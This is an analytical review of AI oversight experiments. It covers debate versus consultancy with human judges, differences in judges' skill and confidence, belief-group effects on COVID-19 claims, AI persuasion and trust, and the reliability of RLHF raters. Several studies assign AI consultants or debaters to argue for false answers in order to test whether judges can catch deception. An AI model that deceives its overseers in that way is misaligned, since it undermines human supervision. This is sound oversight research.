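The calculation is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that different people judged the debates and the consultancies. For anyone who judged both, skill largely cancels out of the difference. If everyone had judged debates and consultancies in the same proportion, p would have stayed close to 0.04. But the mix of judges changed during the study, so skill cancelled out only partly.

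The mixed model adjusts for the changing mix and gives p = 0.0487. This is probably a little too low, since p-values from such models tend to be too small when there are few judges. Treating the result as a t-statistic with 18 degrees of freedom, a rough allowance for having 19 judges, gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The evidence for a gain is therefore moderate, and the size of the gain is very uncertain. Even if the judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 21 points.

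In the same appendix, Michael and colleagues checked whether the choice of story determined the outcome. If nearly everyone had answered correctly on some stories and incorrectly on others, results would have varied less within stories than across the whole dataset. The two variances were similar, at 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall for human debates, and 0.19 and 0.20 for human consultancies. However, there were only two or three sessions per story, so this check could have detected only a strong effect.

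The appendix has no similar check for debaters, and the model has no term for differences between them, although some were presumably better at arguing than others. If the stronger honest debaters happened to take part in more debates than consultancies, debate would look better than it is.

Khan and colleagues used a stronger design. Each of their 21 judges worked under all four conditions about equally often, and all four conditions used the same 47 questions, so most differences in judge skill and question difficulty cancel out. Across 953 test judgments, accuracy was 88 percent with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. Debate's advantage was significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048).

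Debate helps some judges more than others, and this variation still adds error. If individual gains have a true standard deviation of 5 points and the judgments are otherwise independent, the first p-value rises only to about 0.002, but the second rises to about 0.06. For judges like these 21, the result for finished transcripts is therefore the most secure finding in these four studies.

Khan and colleagues also report that people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time. Debate's gain over this baseline is 28 points, but they measured the baseline on a different set of 24 questions, so the gain over consultancy is a cleaner comparison.

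### How much the judges differed

Parrish and colleagues provide the best evidence that some judges are consistently better than others. For each of the workers who had completed at least ten questions in all three conditions, they compared accuracy across conditions:

| Pair of conditions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Story alone / story, snippets and arguments | 0.43 |
| Story alone / story and snippets | 0.30 |
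| Story and snippets / story, snippets and arguments | 0.15 |

These correlations are modest at least partly because scores based on a few dozen questions are noisy. If the true standard deviation between workers was 8 points and each answered 20 to 40 questions per condition, perfectly stable skill would produce a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.55. Workers who were good at finding the answer in the story therefore seem to have stayed good when they also had arguments to read, perhaps because they kept searching the story and paid little attention to the debate.

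In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate, which makes sense if the arguments added little useful information to the snippets.

Michael and colleagues write that judges "vary in skill". They report that the top two judges had perfect records over 36 human debates, and that every judge in the top half was correct at least 90 percent of the time.

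Chance could easily produce the scores of the top half of the judges. For a judge with a true accuracy of 84 percent, the standard deviation of the score over eight debates is √(0.84 × 0.16/8), or about 13 percentage points. Among many equally good judges with this accuracy, about a quarter would have perfect scores and the median judge would get seven out of eight, or 87.5 percent. With ten debates each, about half would score 90 percent or more.

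The perfect records are harder to attribute to chance. There were only 154 debates in total, so at most eight judges could have judged 18 each. If there were eight such judges, all with a true accuracy of 84 percent, the chance that at least two would have perfect records is about 4 percent. So the judges probably differed in skill, but these records don't show by how much. The mixed model's estimate for human debates corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points at this level of accuracy. With eight debates per judge, a true spread of that size would widen the observed spread only from 13 points to 14.

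In the same model, the estimated difference between judges is much bigger for AI consultancy. Taken at face value, the estimates mean that a judge one standard deviation below average would be right about 52 percent of the time, and a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 97 percent of the time.

This is plausible, because participants learned that an AI consultant arguing for the wrong answer would often give itself away when a judge asked it to summarise the story or discuss the other answer. Judges were more accurate when the AI consultant was dishonest (87 percent) than when it was honest (74 percent). A judge who knew to ask these questions could do very well, while one who didn't would have to guess how far to trust the consultant. But the estimate comes from 76 consultancies, about four per judge, so the true spread could be far smaller.

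Khan and colleagues plot each judge's accuracy and conclude that judges varied less in debate than in consultancy. They trace the difference to dishonest consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Part of the difference must come from chance, because each judge saw about 23 debates but only about 11 dishonest consultancies, and accuracy in those consultancies was closer to 50 percent, where chance has more effect. If all the judges had been equally skilled, their accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debate and 12 to 15 in dishonest consultancies. Debate may still make judges more similar in accuracy, which would be useful in practice, but a plot of raw scores can't establish that.

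### Who was responsible for the mistakes

Researchers in both positive studies read every session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong. The percentages in the table are shares of these sessions, and a session could have several problems.

| Problem | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues |
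|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side didn't answer its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |

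The percentages for human debaters rest on few cases, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies. Khan and colleagues had 161 mistakes in total.

Judges in the first study lost accuracy by ending debates too early. In a quarter of the debates they judged incorrectly, they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. In another 8 percent, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before the debaters could respond to the new reasoning. If the judges had continued and reached the right answer in all of these debates, about eight in total, accuracy would have risen from 84 to 90 percent.

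Khan and colleagues fixed the length of debates at three rounds, partly to prevent this problem. A judge's patience could therefore hardly change the measured gain in their study, though it could in the other. Fixing the length makes the protocol less dependent on the overseer, and a developer could do the same without finding more patient people.

Both teams regard weak honest debaters as a major cause of error and expect debate to work better as debaters improve. This is reasonable, but the tags don't separate the judge's contribution to an error from the debater's. A more careful judge might have asked for the missing quotation, or noticed that neither side had provided one. The researchers also knew the right answer when they read the transcripts, which makes a missed argument look more obvious than it was.

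Khan and colleagues combined the four to eight judgments they had collected per question in each condition. With six votes, debate accuracy rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, and weighting votes by confidence worked best. If judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote of six judges with 88 percent accuracy would reach 98.6 percent. The observed accuracy was close to this, so the judges rarely made mistakes on the same questions.

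The result means that few questions misled most of the judges. When a weak argument led one judge to the wrong answer, others usually still got the question right. Those others weren't necessarily better judges, because the same person can slip on one question and succeed on the next. Stable differences in skill and momentary slips both produce disagreement, and only repeated measurements of each judge can separate them. A developer who collects several judgments per question benefits in either case.

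Carro and colleagues found a similar benefit for a less select group of participants. They combined the answers of people who had read debates on little-known technologies, weighting each answer by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it (p = 0.028). Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

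### Whether confident judges are right

A developer could use only the verdicts that judges are confident in. This works if judges' confidence reflects their accuracy, and the studies have mixed results on how well it does.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' stated probabilities differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. But judges who were at least 95 percent sure after a human debate were right only 88 percent of the time. Keeping only those judgments would have raised accuracy by just 4 points.

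In contrast, the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were underconfident in debates. When judges read finished debates, keeping only verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence would have retained 65 percent of the questions, with 94 percent accuracy. These judges had practised matching their confidence to their accuracy, and the answer form capped their confidence at 95 percent.

Carro's participants had no comparable training. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3 percent overall and 74.0 percent for answers with a confidence of at least 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their more confident answers were more often correct, but a rating of 75 was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer than the same rating from a trained judge in Khan's study. The questions were also harder for Carro's participants, so training may not fully explain the difference. Researchers would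 need to check a confidence threshold tuned on one group of judges before applying it to another.

### Subjects that a quotation can't settle

Debates about a short story suit judges who can't read it, because a few quotations often decide the question. Debates that depend on long arguments are harder to judge. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people debate counterintuitive physics problems. According to Michael and colleagues, a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that both debaters knew it was wrong but neither could confidently locate the error. A judge with no physics training has little hope of finding it. Michael and colleagues did not see this as a significant problem in their own debates.

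The NYU coding pilots were designed to create a larger gap in expertise. Five people who couldn't program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. In each pilot, every participant judged two debates and two consultancies, and everyone worked on the same four questions. The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4 Turbo. The second used harder ones and Claude 3 Opus, which received a step-by-step record of what the code did. The model arguing for the wrong output got a version that another copy of the model had altered to support that output.

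The researchers stopped because the models were poor opponents. On easy questions, they couldn't argue competently for the wrong output, and on harder ones both the honest and the dishonest side made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help when the instructions implied misleading anyone. Judges did well in consultancy as a result, and the researchers concluded that the setting was invalid, since an experiment on supervising deceptive experts needs experts who can deceive.

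Consultancy accuracy is a sensible check on the setting, but it too depends on the judges. These five had already faced many dishonest consultants in Khan's experiments. People without that experience might have been easier to fool, which would have made the same models look like more capable liars. The pilots are too small to show whether this matters. Each had ten debates and ten consultancies, so a difference between them would have a standard error of nearly 20 points. The researchers did not treat the outcome as evidence against debate.

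Michael and colleagues had a milder version of the problem. Judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when humans did the arguing, but 2 points less accurate when GPT-4 did. They interpret this as a sign that debate becomes more valuable as debaters become more skilled. However, the 12-point difference between these results has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance.

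### One judgment per person

Newer trials use more judges and ask questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19, on which many already held firm views. Carro and colleagues asked about technologies that most people know little about. Because each participant in their study judged only one debate or consultancy, the judgments of people who worked alone are independent of one another, and a small group of unusually good judges cannot determine the result.

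Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. This supports the claim that debate improved judgments, but it doesn't establish that debate works better than consultancy. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Debate leads by 19 points if the changes in accuracy are compared instead, but the debate group also started 10 points lower and had more mistakes to correct.

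One judgment per person can't show how much overseers differ. Having each participant judge four debates and four consultancies would still keep the design effect small, and would give a first estimate of how much the benefit of debate varies across several hundred judges.

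## Experiments that select judges by their beliefs

An average gain of 10 points could mean that debate helps every judge by 10 points, or that it helps half of them by 25 and makes the other half 5 points worse. The second is a concern on disputed subjects, where people may accept whichever debater agrees with them. The human experiment on COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* addresses this by using equal numbers of judges with opposite views.

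### Two groups of judges

The researchers surveyed 650 Prolific users in the United States, filtered by whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. They asked about the origin of the virus, the safety and effectiveness of vaccines, and masks. The researchers classed people as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The mainstream group held the usual scientific views.

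The researchers shortlisted 158 people for clear and consistent answers and a balance of demographic groups, then kept 68, with 34 in each belief group. Someone who trusted vaccines but thought the virus was man-made would have fitted neither group. The experiment therefore compares only the two ends of a range of opinion.

Each judge assessed claims related to their survey answers. One false claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospitalised patients. The judge called the claim true or false, gave a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument and then answered again. In consultancy, GPT-4o argued for a randomly assigned verdict and the judge wrote a response after each round. Debate used much the same format, with two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides. The models could cite web pages from a collection that included misinformation, and judges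 could not consult the sources themselves.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 68 | 51 |
| Sessions with mainstream judges | 227 | 232 |
| Sessions with sceptical judges | 221 | 216 |
| Final accuracy | about 60% | 70% |
| Brier score before the arguments | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| Brier score after the arguments | 0.335 | 0.231 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Debate improved judges' scores from slightly worse than 0.25 to slightly better. After consultancy, judges scored worse than 0.25.

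If the sessions were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for debate's 10-point lead in accuracy would run from about 4 to 16 points. The published version of the paper adds human judges of climate claims and reports a lead of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 result is at the top of that range, so the lead on climate claims was presumably close to 4 points. A 4-point lead would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero in an experiment as large as the COVID-19 one.

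### Consultancy came first

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions before any of them saw a debate. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debate phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with more practice, and both differences could make debate look better than it is.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the 17 people left out were 10 points less accurate than the rest, removing them would raise the average by only 2.5 points. Practice could add to this, since workers in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues improved by about 4 points during that experiment. The same improvement here would leave debate with a lead of 3.5 points.

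The Brier scores before the arguments were almost the same in the two phases, so the selected judges evidently didn't know much more about the claims. They could still have been better at following arguments, or more wary of AI models after several conversations with a consultant who was often wrong. Comparing the debate sessions with the same 51 people's consultancy sessions would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

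### What the gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points mean

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Both figures are final accuracy in debate minus final accuracy in consultancy. The abstract describes the second as debate helping sceptics who had initially misjudged claims, which makes it sound like a change from before the debate to after it.

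The numbers of sessions allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty:

| | Debate's lead over consultancy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Sceptical judges | 4.7 points | −4 to 14 |
| Difference between the groups | 10.4 points | −2 to 23 |

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is fairly strong for mainstream judges and weak for sceptical ones. The evidence that the two groups differ is also weak.

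The researchers tested the difference using a mixed model with an interaction between belief and protocol. Switching from consultancy to debate multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by a factor 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptical judges. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are compatible with no difference. The model has an intercept for each judge but no terms for how much debate helps a particular judge or how difficult a claim is. Adding those terms would probably widen the interval. An experiment would need about three times as many sessions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

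Sceptics gained less from debate than mainstream judges did, mainly because they did better against a lone consultant. In consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of answering correctly were 0.70 times those of sceptics (p = 0.11), a deficit of 8 or 9 points. In debate, the ratio was 1.10 (p = 0.66), an advantage of about 2 points. People who doubt official advice may also doubt a chatbot, but sceptics' better results in consultancy could equally be due to chance.

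The researchers suggest that debate may equalise performance across belief groups. This is possible, but with so few judges, failing to find a difference is weak evidence of equality. The interval for the debate sessions ranges from mainstream judges being 8 points less accurate than sceptics to being 10 points more accurate.

Even with this uncertainty, the interval makes it unlikely that sceptics' accuracy was more than about 4 points lower in debate than in consultancy. A much larger drop could have occurred if debate had merely entrenched their views, and an average over one pool of judges could have hidden it. Reporting the two groups' gains separately also lets readers estimate the average gain for a population with a different mix of beliefs. Debaters made similar arguments to both groups. AI raters found that debaters relied on conflicting evidence in about two thirds of the claims,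 whichever group was judging, so different tactics probably don't explain the difference in gains.

### What else differs between the groups

Researchers can randomly assign a protocol but not a judge's opinion of vaccines, so sceptical and mainstream judges may also differ in politics, education, trust in institutions and how hard they work at the task. Any of these could change how much debate helps.

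The interaction model adjusts only for experience with AI models. Adding politics or education as ordinary control variables would account for some people being more accurate overall, but not for some people gaining more from debate. If people who trust institutions gain more from debate whatever they think about COVID-19, that gain will appear in the analysis as an effect of their beliefs. Separating the two effects would also require an interaction between trust and protocol.

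The groups may also start from different accuracies, so their improvements from before the debate to after it would not be directly comparable.

One solution is to choose topics so that each judge holds a correct belief about one and a false belief about another. Comparing each judge's performance across the two topics largely cancels out differences in education, trust and general diligence. Another solution is to pick an obscure subject, give a random half of the participants a misleading article about it, and correct the misinformation afterwards. Beliefs formed this way would be unrelated to politics, but they would be less deeply held than beliefs about vaccines and probably easier to change.

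Carro and colleagues partly followed the second design by choosing little-known technologies, but they did not assign beliefs at random. They calculated their minimum sample size to detect an interaction between prior belief and protocol, assuming an effect that psychologists would call medium but that is very large for right-or-wrong answers. With about 170 people across debate and consultancy, the difference between the two belief groups' gains would have a standard error of about 15 points. The study could easily miss a difference of 10 points, like the one in the COVID-19 experiment.

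### Trust in AI

Other experiments measure people's dispositions directly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants first rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Each then described the theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, and rated their belief again.

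Across three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by a further 2.1 points for each extra point of trust, a difference of about 13 points between the two ends of the trust scale. But people with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points on average, so trust affected the size of the effect but was not necessary for it.

A randomised comparison in the same paper also suggests that the source matters less than the arguments. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not substantially weaken its effect. The effect was substantially weaker when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning.

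*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested the prediction that people who trusted AI more, or had used language models before, would be more likely to reverse a judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. Neither trust nor prior use predicted reversals. People reversed more often when they had less confidence in their judgment or found the question harder.

The two results may be compatible. If we assume plausible standard deviations of 1.5 for trust scores and 25 points for changes in belief, the effect that Costello and colleagues found would be a correlation of about 0.13. An experiment would need nearly 500 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The studies also differ in topic, since the study of older adults concerned moral persuasion, where the AI has no factual answer to supply.

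Trust also changes with experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI adviser with a good or bad record. Participants answered reasoning questions and discussed five of them with the adviser. When they were shown the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed an adviser with a perfect record 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong 21 percent of the time. When they weren't shown the correct answers, they followed the good adviser 38 percent of the time and the bad one 48 percent.

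A judge's trust at the end of an oversight experiment may therefore depend heavily on whether the researchers revealed the answers along the way. Real overseers will often work without that feedback, so their initial trust may be unlikely to become more accurate.

### Being hard to persuade and being a good judge

Jones and colleagues also gave participants personality questionnaires. One measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 points less persuaded by the advisers. A scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion was only weakly and inconsistently related to the results.

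It is tempting to conclude that overseers should have a high need for cognition. But someone who is hard to persuade will also resist correct arguments. If an adviser always argues against a judge's first answer, then

change in accuracy = wt − (1 − w)f

Here w is the share of judges who start out wrong, t is the share of those whom a true argument persuades, and f is the share of initially correct judges whom a false argument misleads.

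The first experiment by Jones and colleagues fits this description. In the last of the five conversations, 123 students discussed a question they had been unsure about, and GPT-4.5 always disagreed with them. About 49 percent started out wrong. The model persuaded 76 percent of students when it argued for the truth and 82 percent when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that was not significant. The formula gives 0.49 × 0.76 − 0.51 × 0.82, a fall of about 5 points, and observed accuracy fell from 51 to 47 percent.

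If a higher need for cognition lowered both t and f by 3.9 points, accuracy would change by less than a tenth of a point. A trait helps an oversight protocol only if it widens the gap between t and f, so that true arguments move the person more than false ones do. A study that reports only how much people were persuaded can't show whether a trait does this.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the AI always argued against the theory. If the theory is false, persuading someone always corrects an error, so trusting and persuadable people look like better judges. They would have no such advantage in a consultancy where the model argues for falsehoods half the time. Selecting overseers by their trust in AI therefore requires knowing how often the AI will mislead them.

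### Confidence in a particular answer

Confidence predicts people's reactions more consistently than general traits do. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, each additional 10 points of initial confidence lowered the log-odds of being persuaded by 0.12 (p = 0.002). At that rate, someone with a 70 percent chance of changing their answer at a confidence of 20 would have about a 50 percent chance at a confidence of 90.

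Across the four experiments, true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident. Very confident people may know enough about a question to recognise a bad argument. If so, domain knowledge would widen the gap between t and f even though it makes people harder to persuade overall.

Carro and colleagues studied accuracy instead of persuasion. Participants with low confidence before a debate improved by about 4 points more than those with high confidence, but the difference was not significant (p > 0.15). Several of the low-confidence participants presumably had more to gain because they were closer to guessing.

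This kind of confidence varies by question. The same judge may be certain about vaccines and unsure about masks, so a developer can't recruit for it as Khan and colleagues recruited for strong reasoning. Experimenters can record it before every debate, and many already do. They should also measure stable traits beforehand. Jones and colleagues gave the susceptibility scale after the five conversations, and Costello and colleagues used open-mindedness scores that participants in an earlier experiment had provided about 12 days after talking to the AI. Scores collected after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation whose effect they are supposed to explain.

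## Human feedback studies

Developers who train a model on people's ratings usually have no answer key, so they can't count how often a rater is right, as researchers can in debate and sandwiching experiments. The raters' judgments become the standard the model is trained to meet, including any mistakes that many raters share. Most research on raters therefore measures how much they agree with one another or with their own earlier ratings.

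### From a rater's choice to a reward

A rater typically reads a request and two responses, and marks which response is better. From many such labels the developer trains a reward model, a second AI system that gives each response a score. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

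probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50 percent probability that a rater prefers A, and a score 1.1 higher for A gives 75 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so if three out of four raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 1.1.

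The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose everyone in one group picks A three times out of four, while in another group three quarters of the people always pick A and the rest always pick B. Both groups produce the same proportion of labels for A and the same scores, but the trained model will consistently give the minority in the second group the answer they do not want.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, describes the common remedy of multiplying the difference in scores by a reliability parameter for each rater. If the scores differ by 1.1, a rater whose parameter is 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 90 percent of the time, and one whose parameter is 0.5 picks it 63 percent of the time. This works if raters share a ranking and differ only in how carefully they apply it. It doesn't describe a rater who wants shorter answers than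 the others do, or one who is reliable on cooking but guesses on tax law.

Careless labels can do damage that developers don't notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. With 10 percent reversed, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16 percent reversed for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs too.

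### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who choose at random will still agree on about half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs. One prefers the left-hand response 60 times and the other 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. If their choices were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 50 percent of the pairs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, so their agreement is 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

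The same observed agreement can give very different kappas. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80 percent of the time, but one type was so common that chance alone would have produced 65 percent agreement, and a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.43. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 test items and another accepted 199. Chance agreement was 99.5 percent, the same as observed agreement, so kappa was zero. This result came from the choice of items, not from a fault in the raters. Nearly all the items were acceptable, so the test couldn't show whether either rater could recognise a bad one.

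For ratings on an ordered scale, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Two raters who strongly prefer opposite responses lower kappa much more than two who call the same response "slightly better" and "much better".

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that keep each rater's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both far from full agreement. The higher value doesn't show that HelpSteer2 had better raters, since the tasks and scales differed.

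In 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better, even after Zhang and colleagues set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In 11 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so agreement measured on that version would have been higher.

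The researchers read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. A pair can have several causes.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
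| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because any two responses differ in some way. Even if raters had picked at random, a reader could still have attributed many of their disagreements to length or format. To show that a rater has a particular taste, researchers need to see that person make the same kind of choice repeatedly.

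In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every result on a five-point scale. One speaker's rating rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's didn't change significantly. Each speaker gave 2,320 ratings, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. At least one common kind of disagreement, over how much output is enough, can therefore come from a stable difference between people.

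Reward models tend not to reflect differences between raters. Zhang and colleagues trained several and found that the models scored one response higher than the other by about as much when raters had split as when they had agreed. This happened even when the training data included every individual vote instead of only the majority's. A modified model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at identifying the pairs that raters disagreed on.

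### The same rater on another day

The same person can also judge the same comparison differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one response in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Nobody else could say which response they should prefer. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called their choice "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few repeats that difference could be due to chance.

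If two people had identical tastes but were each this changeable, they would also agree with each other only about 68 percent of the time. So that level of agreement between different raters is not evidence that they want different things.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, a rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion and answered because the task required an answer. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. In one of these, a person scored the same neutral answer about whether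 the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer a request. On pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a more technical version. Wording probably influences raters, but these requests may not be fully equivalent. On average, people rated the first version 15 points more harmful, which could be reasonable because it explicitly mentions ignoring alarms.

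Removing raters who seem inconsistent could remove careful, lenient raters along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues scored each person's inconsistency by how much their ratings varied within a topic, compared with a random sample of all that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, using only that half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests. But requests on the same topic can differ greatly in severity, so someone who carefully separates mild from serious requests about self-injury will look less consistent on this measure than someone who condemns the whole topic.

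Repeated items are a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At a true consistency of 68 percent, a score from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect someone who answers at random but too large to rank ordinary raters.

Raters' explanations of their choices can reveal little about how they chose. Wu had 50 Prolific workers compare AI responses and, in four trials each, secretly swapped the response they had chosen for the one they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The workers noticed the swap in only 9 percent of the 200 trials. Their explanations for choices they hadn't made were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write. This is a reason for caution about screening methods like that of Khan and colleagues,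 who removed judges partly for poor written explanations. A missed swap doesn't mean the original choice was wrong, since the worker made that choice before the swap.

### Fatigue and strain

An overseer's accuracy can change during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses image labels from 2,571 crowd workers, each of whom sorted 200 pictures in sequence. Their average accuracy was 94.9 percent. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for a long stretch, then declined and partly recovered, and still passed eight of ten attention checks. The researchers chose these workers because their patterns were especially clear, so they aren't typical. Still, a screening test at the start of the session would have been little help in predicting the first worker's accuracy at the end.

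Agreement between raters can also fall over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three raters increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and two of them did so most in the batches where kappa fell fastest. The average run grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The researchers interpret this as working on autopilot, which fits the fall in kappa, but a change in the material could also lengthen runs. Three equally common labels in random order produce an average run of 1.5, which rises to 1.8 if one label's share grows to 60 percent and the others fall to 20 percent each.

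Collecting more ratings can average out the noise from fatigue that affects each rater independently, but not a change that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer immediately comforting responses. If a fifth of the labels came from raters in that state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response, overall preference would shift by 3 points however many labels the developer bought. Their suggestion is a hypothesis, and they did not measure any raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, and it isn't known how far it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

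### How much of the variance comes from raters

Published estimates of the raters' share range from 2 to 29 percent, partly because studies divide up the variance differently.

| Study | Raters | Differences in strictness | Items | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | 2.4% | 15.8% (grading criterion only) | 81.8% |
| Sadab and Sakhawat | 3 Bangla speakers | 29.1% | 7.3% | 63.6% |

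Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians on whether an AI's medical answer met a given criterion. Only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments came from some physicians consistently passing more answers than others. This small share does not show that physicians are interchangeable, because the model has no term for the individual case and leaves all other differences between cases and physicians in the unexplained variation.

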